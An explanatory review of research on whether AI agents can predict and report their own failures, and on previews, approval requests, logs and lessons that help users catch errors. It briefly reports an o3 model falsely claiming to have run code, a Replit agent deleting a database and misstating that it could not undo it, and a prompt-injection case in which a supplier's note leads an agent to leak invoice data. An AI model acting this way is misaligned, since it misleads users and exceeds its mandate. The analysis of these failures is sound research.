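A list can be useful without covering every task. It could cover the agent's access rights, which are finite even if its tasks aren't, such as whether it can send mail, delete files permanently or pay with a saved card. That list would have helped Fowler more than a forecast of how Operator would shop for eggs. It would be hard to print in a manual because each user connects different accounts, but the product could generate it from the connections that are switched on.

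Known failures are harder to list. Some, such as inventing court cases, are easy to describe. Others are as peculiar as that of the grid agent, which could fetch a key from across the room but not from beside it, and users would not read a list of hundreds of those. Makers would have to choose the common or serious failures and revise the list with each new version.

The more serious objection is that people may assume everything missing from the list is safe. Cabrera et al. found that people relied more on the system where they had no description of a failure. That would be dangerous if nobody had tested those cases.

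Suppose a user gives a system 1,000 tasks. The system makes 70 errors on 100 tasks of a kind its maker has listed as unreliable, and 45 errors on the other 900. A user without the list who checks half the tasks at random will miss about 57 errors. A user with the list who checks only the 100 listed tasks will miss 45, while checking a fifth as many tasks. But if each unlisted error does twice as much damage as a listed one, the errors missed by the user with the list will do more damage, 90 units against 80. If the list also named the tasks the maker had tested and found reliable, that user could spend some of the time saved checking the tasks in neither group.

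## Can the system itself say what it can and cannot do?

AI systems can often predict somewhat better than chance which tasks they will fail, but they usually overestimate how often they will succeed. Users may still be tempted to ask them, because an answer takes only seconds and can address the user's particular task, whereas a maker's list of what the system can do covers only kinds of task.

To give useful answers, a system needs three separate abilities: predicting before it starts whether it will succeed, noticing when the work is going wrong, and expressing its doubts in a way that changes what the user does. A coding agent might make a sensible forecast and then miss its own mistake an hour later. It might also notice the mistake but mention it only late in a long, positive report, where the user may miss it.

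### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. If it gives many tasks a 70% chance of success, it should succeed on about 70% of them. A system discriminates if it states higher confidence on tasks where it succeeds than on tasks where it fails.

Suppose two systems attempt the same ten tasks, and each succeeds on the same five:

| | Forecast for the five successes | Forecast for the five failures |
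|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 50% |
| System B | 95% | 90% |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help the user choose between tasks. System B discriminates perfectly, but a user who takes its numbers literally will give it all ten tasks. Researchers measure overconfidence as the average forecast minus the success rate:

overconfidence = (1/*N*) Σ *p*ᵢ − success rate

Here *N* is the number of tasks and *p*ᵢ is the forecast for task *i*. Overconfidence is zero for system A and 42.5 percentage points for system B. The AUROC, which measures discrimination, is 0.5 for system A and 1 for system B.

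System B is easier to fix. Anyone with a record of its results could learn that a forecast of "90%" means it will fail. A record of system A's results wouldn't help, because system A gives every task the same forecast.

### Forecasts before the work starts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They showed each model 1,140 short programming tasks and asked it to estimate its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. In the instructions, they warned that a failure would be very costly.

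Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The researchers had to switch off the models' reasoning, because a model that reasons first could solve the whole task before predicting whether it would succeed.

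In a second experiment, the models could learn from their results. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for each accepted task it succeeded at and lost $1 for each one it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. If a model accepts a share *a* of the tasks it can do and a share *b* of those it can't, its average profit per contract offered is (*a* − *b*)/2 dollars. A model that accepts everything therefore averages zero, one that accepts 70% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't averages 20 cents, and one that accepts exactly the tasks it can do averages 50 cents.

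GPT-4.1 accepted almost as many contracts at the end as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. It had become more cautious and declined more of the contracts it already considered doubtful, but it was no better at telling which tasks it could do. All the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time.

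These were good conditions for learning. The models got immediate feedback on whether they had succeeded, and instructions to treat a failure as a sign of overconfidence. Most users give no such instructions and often can't tell whether an answer was right. Most of the tasks were also ones that either every model or no model could do, and these are probably easier to tell apart than ordinary tasks.

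People are often overconfident too, though Barkan and colleagues did not test people. They cite a 2025 study by Cash and colleagues in which language models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better, on trivia and hand-drawn pictures. A user who ignores the system's forecast and makes their own may therefore do no better.

### Noticing failure along the way

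Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repairs that required many steps, and after each step asked the model how likely it was to succeed. They expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about the task, but only four of the ten distinguished the repairs they completed from those they failed significantly better after finishing than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that could reason before answering did no better than the others.

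The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, so their forecasts at first became more informative. But it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they would fail, and by the later steps this had cancelled the improvement. A user who asked for an update early on would have learned more than one who waited.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested slightly newer models on 100 harder programming tasks. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance of success before, during and after it:

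| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Reading the finished code did not improve the forecasts and may have made them worse, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, a model forecast a 45% chance that an agent's change to a web browser would work, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing the code, the model raised its forecast to 82%, but the code failed.

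Claude's average forecast fell from 58% when the work was a quarter done to 17% when it was three quarters done. Barkan and colleagues found that the Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. The results may differ because Kaddour and colleagues' tasks were harder or because their prompt asked about signs of confusion. Claude's doubts were not a useful warning of failure, because they were almost as common on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, and its confidence fell slightly more on the successes.

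Asking the reviewer to find bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, made all three models less overconfident. On one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The reviewer asked to find bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the missing information and gave the fix a 25% chance, and the fix did fail. For Claude and Gemini, the estimated chance of success fell more for failed attempts than for successful ones. This suggests that the reviewers found real problems, though again the differences could be due to chance.

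GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount on every task. Kaddour and colleagues made GPT's original forecasts much better calibrated by adjusting them with a formula based on its past results. But because the forecasts were so poor at separating tasks GPT would complete from tasks it would fail, the adjusted ones would be close to 35% for nearly every task, much like system A's.

A second opinion from another company's model might not help either. Before the work started, the three models made the same prediction about a task's success in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

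Users who give an agent the same errand every week want to know whether it will succeed this time. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small Qwen2.5 agents on simulated household tasks. In the first few steps, the agents' confidence separated the tasks they tended to complete from those they tended to fail, with an AUROC of about 0.83. But among attempts at the same task, confidence at the first step predicted success no better than chance. Even confidence over all the steps was a worse predictor than the number of steps, since long attempts tended to fail. The early-step comparison had only about 20 tasks with both successes and failures, and the models are old, so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

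### How often models guess

The best recent figures concern facts, not tasks. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test by a firm that compares AI models, and it measures both what a model knows and how often it guesses. It has 3,000 open questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, in fields such as law, health and business. The firm's "hallucination rate" is:

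wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out questions the model answered correctly, so the rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100%, while one that declined all 100 would have a rate of zero.

The table shows approximate results per 100 questions, based on rates and scores from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Claude's figures are calculated from its rate and its overall score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

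| | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Claude's hallucination rate is 50%, but only about one in six of its responses was wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra also answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, which someone choosing a model by hallucination rate alone would miss. Someone who couldn't check the answers might still prefer a Gemini model.

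OpenAI's rates have not fallen steadily. On earlier versions of the test, VentureBeat reported 51% for GPT-5.1, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Figures from different versions are hard to compare. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, but Gemini 4 Argon's was 4%, down from 15% a few weeks earlier in the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

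The test also measures what a model can recall, whereas many products let the model search the web. A low rate is encouraging for someone who wants to know a historical date, but it is weak evidence of whether an agent will report that it can't finish an expense claim.

### How people respond to doubt

How a system expresses doubt affects whether people act on that doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine that ran on a language model. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

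An answer can also seem confident without stating how likely it is to be right. In the experiments in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Fluent writing may have a similar effect, since the consultants who used GPT-4 wrote more coherent recommendations even when they chose the wrong brand.

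Steyvers and colleagues then reworded each explanation to sound more or less sure depending on the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which ordinary users don't see. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities contained useful information about the model's errors that its ordinary explanations left out.

A system can tell users what it can and cannot do only if it has that information. The forecasts the coding agents made after the work differed little between successes and failures, so putting them into words would have cast doubt on good and bad work almost equally. Careful phrasing could also lead users to trust such forecasts more than they should.

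### Questions about tools and features

Users also ask simpler questions, such as whether a chatbot can open a spreadsheet or whether an agent can undo a deletion. These questions have definite answers, but the model may lack the information to give them. Its training text mostly predates the product and may describe older systems. The list of tools it receives may also leave out features that only the user can operate, such as a restore button in a menu. For example, the Replit agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that it could not undo its deletion of his database.

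A model can also claim to have tools it doesn't have. The research organisation Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model that could not run code. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) describes how the model claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. People often report running programs on their laptops, and a language model can produce the same sentence without having a laptop. A user might trust a calculation more if they think a program did it.

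Tools can also stop working during a task. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test called "Broken Search Tool" in its section on avoiding deception. The software around a model usually records which tools are connected and whether each request succeeded, so a product can show users this record instead of relying on the model to describe it.

### The cost of caution

A system could avoid most errors by declining every task that might go wrong, but it would also decline many tasks it could have done. Suppose a system would do 90 out of 100 tasks correctly. It warns the user about eight of the ten tasks it would fail, but also about 27 of the 90 it would do correctly. More than three quarters of its warnings are unnecessary, and users may stop reading them, as pilots stop listening to an alarm after frequent false alarms.

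If the system refuses those tasks instead of warning about them, the user loses 27 correct results to avoid eight errors. Refusing is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a correct result does good. A warning is less of a loss than a refusal because the user can still look at the work and decide whether to check it. An agent has to warn the user before it acts, because a later warning can't prevent the damage.

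How cautious a system should be therefore depends on the user's task. Suppose a right answer on the Artificial Analysis test is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer is worth −*c*, and any other response is worth 0. From the table's figures, Claude Opus 5.5 is the best of the three models if *c* is below about 0.6, Gemini 4 Carbon is best if *c* is between about 0.6 and 4, and the more cautious Argon is best above that. Someone looking for pub quiz ideas could reasonably choose Claude, while someone who can't check an answer about a medicine might prefer Argon, even though it would leave them without an answer about half the time.

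A more cautious system can also get more answers right. GPT-6 Astra guessed much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of questions it answered correctly was four percentage points higher.

A product could let users say how serious an error would be, and then decline tasks or ask for help accordingly. Barkan and colleagues' contracts suggest that models could follow such an instruction, because their decisions to accept or decline were mostly reasonable given their forecasts of success, although those forecasts were too high. If a user wants an agent to act only when its chance of success is above 90%, and the agent estimates 95% for nearly every task, it will still attempt nearly all of them.

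## Do plan previews, explanations and debugging tools help users?

Plan previews, explanations and debugging tools often help people work faster and feel more in control, but the evidence that they help people catch an AI system's mistakes is much weaker. People need some help of this kind because agents are poor at predicting whether they will succeed.

Programmers debug a system by changing its code. For a lay user, debugging means finding out why the system did something unwanted, then changing the instruction, the settings or the system's access so that it doesn't happen again.

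Suppose someone asks an agent to email their flatmate the latest electricity bill. The supplier's website requires a password that the agent doesn't have, so the agent finds last year's bill in the user's mailbox and sends that. The table shows what the user could learn from each kind of aid.

| Aid | When | What the user would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Plan preview | Before | The agent will download the bill and email it, which sounds fine |
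| Simulation | Before | The website needs a password, if the simulator includes the login page |
| Approval request | Before | The agent wants to send "bill.pdf" to the flatmate |
| Progress view | During | The agent is stuck at the login page, if the user is watching |
| Takeover request | During | The website needs a password, which the user can type in |
| Log | After | The login failed, in one entry among dozens |
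| Undo | After | Nothing new, and it can't unsend the email |
| Answer to "Why didn't you send the latest bill?" | After | The agent couldn't log in, if the answer is accurate |

A user who knows about the password can easily fix the problem by logging in for the agent, or by telling it to stop and ask when it can't get a document. But if the agent reports only that it sent the bill, the user has no reason to look for a problem.

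### Editing the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan previews on 248 people from Prolific, a website for paid studies. An agent running on GPT-3.5 planned six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting alarms and arranging a trip to Japan, and carried them out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

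Three of the plans were good and three were flawed. One flawed plan put two currency exchanges into a single step, and the agent missed one of them because it could do only one action per step. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. But editing also spoiled good plans. On the alarm task, about 92% of people who couldn't edit the plan got the right result, compared with about 78% of those who could.

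Checking each action helped most with the trip task, raising the success rate from about 5% to about 22%. The plan for that task was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across all six tasks, neither editing plans nor checking actions significantly changed how often the result was right.

People rarely noticed that a plan was flawed. When they said whether they trusted a plan, they were right 75% to 97% of the time about the good plans, depending on the task and the group, but only 3% to 27% of the time about the flawed ones. Letting people edit the plans didn't improve this.

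GPT-3.5 is very old, and newer models probably write better plans, so users would have fewer flaws to repair. But they could still spoil good plans. Participants also had to learn the rule of one action per step, so some may have spoiled plans that a more flexible agent could have followed.

### Approval requests

An approval request usually shows the next action without the earlier steps that could make it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks harmless.

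The researchers tested four designs for such requests on 80 volunteers from social media. Each person saw one design and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. One design included a full log of the agent's actions. Another gave the same facts but summed up the consequence in a short statement, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
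|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts with the consequence summed up | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People approved far fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. The difference between the summary and the log is less certain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the summary reduced unsafe approvals by about 8 percentage points compared with the log, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

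Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are much rarer and people get used to clicking "approve". Reading carefully also takes time. At 33 seconds each, a hundred requests would take 55 minutes.

Many users stop reading approval requests, or turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files, and finds that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the agent acted without individual approval for each action. Some users choose to work this way because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in one session. In 31 reports, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file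 contains.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users who approve a long series of requests may just be tired or in a hurry. A product that took those approvals as a sign of trust and stopped asking could be making a mistake. The effect of refusing can also be unclear. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent carried on with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set.

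Products can request users' approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some that request approval once for a whole plan, and others that do so only when an agent tries to leave a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work freely.

Software can also block some actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tried this with the program that tracks where each file's contents came from. Without blocking, one agent did something unsafe in 52 of 120 tests with malicious instructions. Blocking reduced this to 6, but it also reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed from 104 to 100 out of 120. The program needs a clear rule from the user, such as "totals only". It also had a complete record of the agent's actions, which real products may not have.

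### Checking while the agent works

Waiting until the end to check an agent's work can waste a lot of time. Suppose an agent edits a picture in 12 ten-second steps and makes a mistake in step 2. If the user finds the mistake at the end, the agent has to redo steps 2 to 12, which takes 110 seconds. If the user finds it after step 4, the agent has to redo only steps 2 to 4, which takes 30 seconds. But each check also takes the user's time, and checking every step could take as long as doing the job themselves.

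In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out the fastest schedule of checks from four quantities: how long a check takes, how long it takes to find an error, how long the agent takes to redo a step, and how likely each step is to be right. They tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community, most of whom used language models at least weekly. A simulated agent filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game.

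People took 229 seconds per task on average when they checked the agent's work along the way, compared with 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, and 81% of them preferred the extra checks. The extra checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent's error came early, made almost no difference when it came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late. Six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, so the checks would probably save less time with a more reliable agent.

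Zhou, Roy and colleagues also examined nine existing agents and found that the agents rarely asked users to confirm their work. When the agents paused, they usually did so because they couldn't continue, for example because they needed login details. Users therefore have to watch the agent if they want to catch other errors early. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, to test whether manipulative website designs would trick them. According to Hossain and colleagues, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the tricks, but it also narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

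An agent can also pause when the user has a choice to make, such as which of two equally cheap products to buy. *Morae* (2025) describes such an agent. Its users felt more aware of its actions and their results than they did with Operator.

### Finding the important step in a log

The log of a failed task often contains the cause of the failure, but most of its entries are irrelevant. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) studied 96 logs of web-browsing agents and found that only about 3 of the 12 steps in an average log mattered for checking the answer. The others included scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

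One tool picks out the important web pages an agent visited and reopens them as the agent saw them, with the same filters and search terms. For example, someone who asked for the cheapest flat in Detroit could see that the agent had searched the wrong place and correct the search on the same page. In a study with 14 people, the tool reduced the time and effort they needed for the tasks they completed correctly. It missed about one in seven of the important pages, so an error could still be on a page it didn't show.

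Finding information faster doesn't necessarily improve people's judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, or checked its work.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

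The second study compared ways to summarise the agent's work. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of its steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two designs were used with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. A flowchart of sensible steps can hide that the agent carried one of them out badly.

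For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary log. But people judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73% before, a difference too small to mean much in a study this small. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the ordinary log. The new design showed a green tick beside every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the record was wrong, which may have reassured them.

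*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) cites psychological research by Koehler in which people thought a claim more likely to be true just because they had seen an explanation for it.

### Undoing the damage

To use undo, people only need to notice that the result is wrong. *Task-State Governance* (2026) tested a control panel that let people return an agent's work to an earlier state. Of the 37 participants, 11 used this option a total of 17 times. When they could supervise the agent only through conversation, two participants returned to an earlier state a total of four times. With the panel, participants also felt more able to recover from errors and trusted the agent more.

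That extra trust could be a problem if people forget which actions they can't undo. An agent can restore a document if it has kept a copy, but it can't unsend an email. People also need to know that the undo function exists, which Jason Lemkin apparently didn't when the Replit agent deleted his database. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests could show whether the user can recover from the action.

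### Explaining why a robot can't do something

Weld and Bansal point out that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. A user who asks "Why did you send last year's bill?" might mean "instead of this year's". In that case the answer is that the agent had no password, which leads the user to change the agent's access. If the user means "instead of asking me", the answer may be that their instructions didn't tell the agent to ask, which leads them to change the instructions.

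Researchers have worked out such explanations most precisely for robots that follow formal plans. *JEDAI* (Shah, Angle and colleagues, 2021) describes a teaching system in which people plan for a simulated robot by joining blocks, such as "move to the counter" and "pick up the can". The system uses the plan to estimate what the person knows about the robot. If the plan tells a one-armed robot to pick up a cup while it is holding a bottle, the system explains that the arm must be empty first. If the plan contains several errors, the system explains only one, to avoid overwhelming the person. Once the plan is valid, the person can watch the simulated robot carry it out.

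*Using Explainable AI and Hierarchical Planning for Outreach with Robots* (Karia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) tested an improved version, JEDAI.Ed, which explains errors while the person is still building the plan and chooses practice tasks to suit their mistakes. Forty-two university students with little or no computer science background made plans for a robot that delivered cans in a coffee shop, half using the original system and half using JEDAI.Ed.

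Students with the improved version solved the final task about 20% faster. About 86% found its explanations helpful, and 90% said the system improved their understanding of what the robot could and couldn't do. The last two figures are the students' own ratings, so they don't show that the students could predict what the robot would do.

The students' gain in speed seems to have come mostly from how their practice tasks were chosen, and the better explanations may not have contributed. Another 19 students used the improved version with randomly chosen practice tasks, and they took about as long as the students with the original system. The study also didn't test whether explanations are better than none, because both versions explained errors.

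Explaining why a task is impossible is harder, because pointing out a mistake in one plan doesn't rule out all the others. In *Why Couldn't You Do That, HAL?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) looked for short explanations of why a planning problem has no solution. One way is to name something that every solution needs and the system can't achieve. If the only door to the kitchen is locked, for example, a robot can't fetch a cup from there, whatever its plan. A user who is told this knows to unlock the door rather than reword the request.

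Such explanations require an accurate description of what each action needs and does, and agents that run on language models usually lack one. Tools that describe capabilities automatically might one day supply this description. A language model can also write its own explanation, but Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that these explanations may not reflect what the model did. JEDAI.Ed avoids this problem by using planning software to work out the reasons and a language model mainly to put them into words.

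### Explanations that users can correct

Explanations are more useful when people can act on them directly. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) tested a program that sorted messages into folders. The program showed users which words had led to each decision and let them change how much those words counted. They understood the program 52% better than users of an ordinary version and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

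That program did only one job, so a correction to one word could improve how it sorted many later messages. Someone who corrects an agent's work on an electricity bill can't be sure the correction will affect how it handles a tax form. They also can't adjust the model as directly, and usually have to reword an instruction and try again.

### Who took part in the studies

The strongest evidence from ordinary users comes from He, Demartini and Gadiraju, who tested plan editing and the approval of individual actions with a broad group of people. JEDAI.Ed helped students without much technical background, but only with simulated robots. The evidence on approval requests comes from volunteers, and the evidence on scheduled checks comes mostly from regular users of language models.

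Researchers have tested most debugging tools for agents on people with more expertise than ordinary users. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) tested a tool for editing agents' messages with 14 researchers and graduate students. *AgentStepper* (2026) had 12 participants, who were computer science students and doctoral candidates. *DiLLS* (2026) studied whether people could find the causes of failures, but not whether their proposed repairs worked.

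Expertise in the task seems to matter more than experience with agents. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent to 36 people who knew at least basic Python. In 71 tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. People fixed 28 of these defects, and in 34 of the other 43 cases they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but people who had used agents more did no better than those who had used them less.

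A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after one in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when they did a task without any defect in between.

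## Can users be taught where a system fails?

Users can learn to recognise some kinds of task that a system does badly, but there is little evidence yet that this improves their work. General lessons about AI have had mixed results. One made people reject good answers more often without clearly helping them avoid bad ones. Teaching is still worth examining, because a user who already knows that an agent does a certain job badly doesn't have to find the mistake in a log or an approval request.

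### Finding something to teach

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage method for teaching users where a model fails. Researchers give the model questions with known answers and sort its replies into right and wrong. A program then looks for failure patterns, meaning kinds of question the model gets wrong unusually often, and describes them in words. The researchers turn each description into advice, such as avoiding the model for equations with one unknown, and teach it to users with practice questions. Finally, they test whether the users have become better at deciding when to rely on the model.

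A pattern is worth teaching only if it accounts for many of the model's errors and separates them from its right answers. Stringham and colleagues measure these two properties for any group of questions:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

Suppose someone tests a chatbot on 250 questions and it gets 50 of them wrong:

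| Kind of question | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 76 | 4 | 8% | 0.05 |
| Recipes | 54 | 6 | 12% | 0.11 |
| Converting units | 48 | 2 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Bus times | 20 | 30 | 60% | 1.50 |
| Crossword clues | 2 | 8 | 16% | 4.00 |

Crossword clues have the highest error ratio, but a lesson about bus times would be more useful because questions about bus times account for 60% of the errors. A user who stops asking about both topics avoids 38 errors and loses 22 right answers. A pattern can also be too broad. "Any question" covers every error, but its error ratio is only 0.25, and the only advice it supports is to stop using the chatbot.

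Stringham and colleagues treat a group as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one question in three wrong. They add that the cutoff should depend on the stakes. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good, and having no answer does neither, the user should avoid any group with an error ratio above 1/*c*. A cutoff of 0.5 therefore corresponds to *c* = 2. For questions about medicines, *c* might be 100, which would make the cutoff 0.01. If all five kinds of question in the table were that serious, all of them would exceed this cutoff, and users would be taught to check every answer.

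### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues were the first to carry out all four stages, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). In one task, people decided whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition system. In the other, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers deliberately included subjects on which that model did unusually well or badly, so that participants would have something to learn.

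Their program looked for groups of similar examples where people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group, and the program searched for examples that wrongly matched the description and asked the model to improve it. One group contained photographs of empty motorways at night. The first description didn't mention that the roads were empty, so the program supplied a busy city street as a counterexample, and the language model corrected the description.

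Each lesson began with an example. The user gave an answer, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then saw the description of the whole group, with more examples and figures for how well people and the AI did on it. At the end, users repeated the lessons they had got wrong. The table shows how often people gave the right answer:

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
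| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and on-screen advice, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons made people significantly more accurate at finding traffic lights (p = 0.042). People also accepted the AI's answer more often, but that alone would not have raised their accuracy, because they and the AI were about equally good at the task. They must also have become better at choosing when to accept it. A simpler lesson, with practice and feedback but no descriptions, brought accuracy to 80.4%, which was not significantly better than no lesson.

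The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people had already learned some of what the lessons taught from GPT-3.5's own explanations, which sometimes indicated that the model couldn't answer. Another possible reason they give is the wide gap between what people and the model could do alone. In both tasks, even the people without lessons had read a short card about the AI's accuracy, so the experiment measured only what lessons add to such a card.

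### Which patterns exist, and can a program find them?

Stringham and colleagues wanted to know why the lessons had failed for the language model. They found that its errors did form patterns, which ruled out one possible explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio above 0.5 in all five mathematics subjects from the same exam collection. In the health subjects, two groups passed the cutoff and covered 36.7% of the errors.

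GPT-4o, the stronger model, had fewer failure patterns to teach than GPT-3.5-turbo. On 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill each one requires, GPT-3.5-turbo had five groups above the cutoff, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2% of its errors. A user who learned that pattern perfectly would have no warning of nearly 90% of GPT-4o's errors. Some of those errors may follow patterns that a list of school skills doesn't capture, but others may be too scattered to teach.

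The researchers then tested whether programs could find the known patterns without seeing the labels. They scored each description from 1 (no match) to 5 (a perfect match) and considered a 4 detailed enough to teach. The simplest method, in which they gave GPT-4o all of a model's wrong answers and asked what they had in common, did best overall. Its average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and the subject. The program from the earlier study never scored above 3.25. Its description of errors in abstract algebra was about complex problem-solving and logical reasoning, which would not help a student work out which questions to avoid.

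Even these scores may overstate how well the programs did. They measure whether a program found the known patterns, but they don't penalize it for adding false ones. A user who learned a false pattern would stop using the system for something it does well.

### Eighteen of twenty people improved

Stringham and colleagues reused the exam questions and descriptions from 2023 in their own user study, but participants no longer had to answer the questions. Instead, they said for each of 20 questions whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again.

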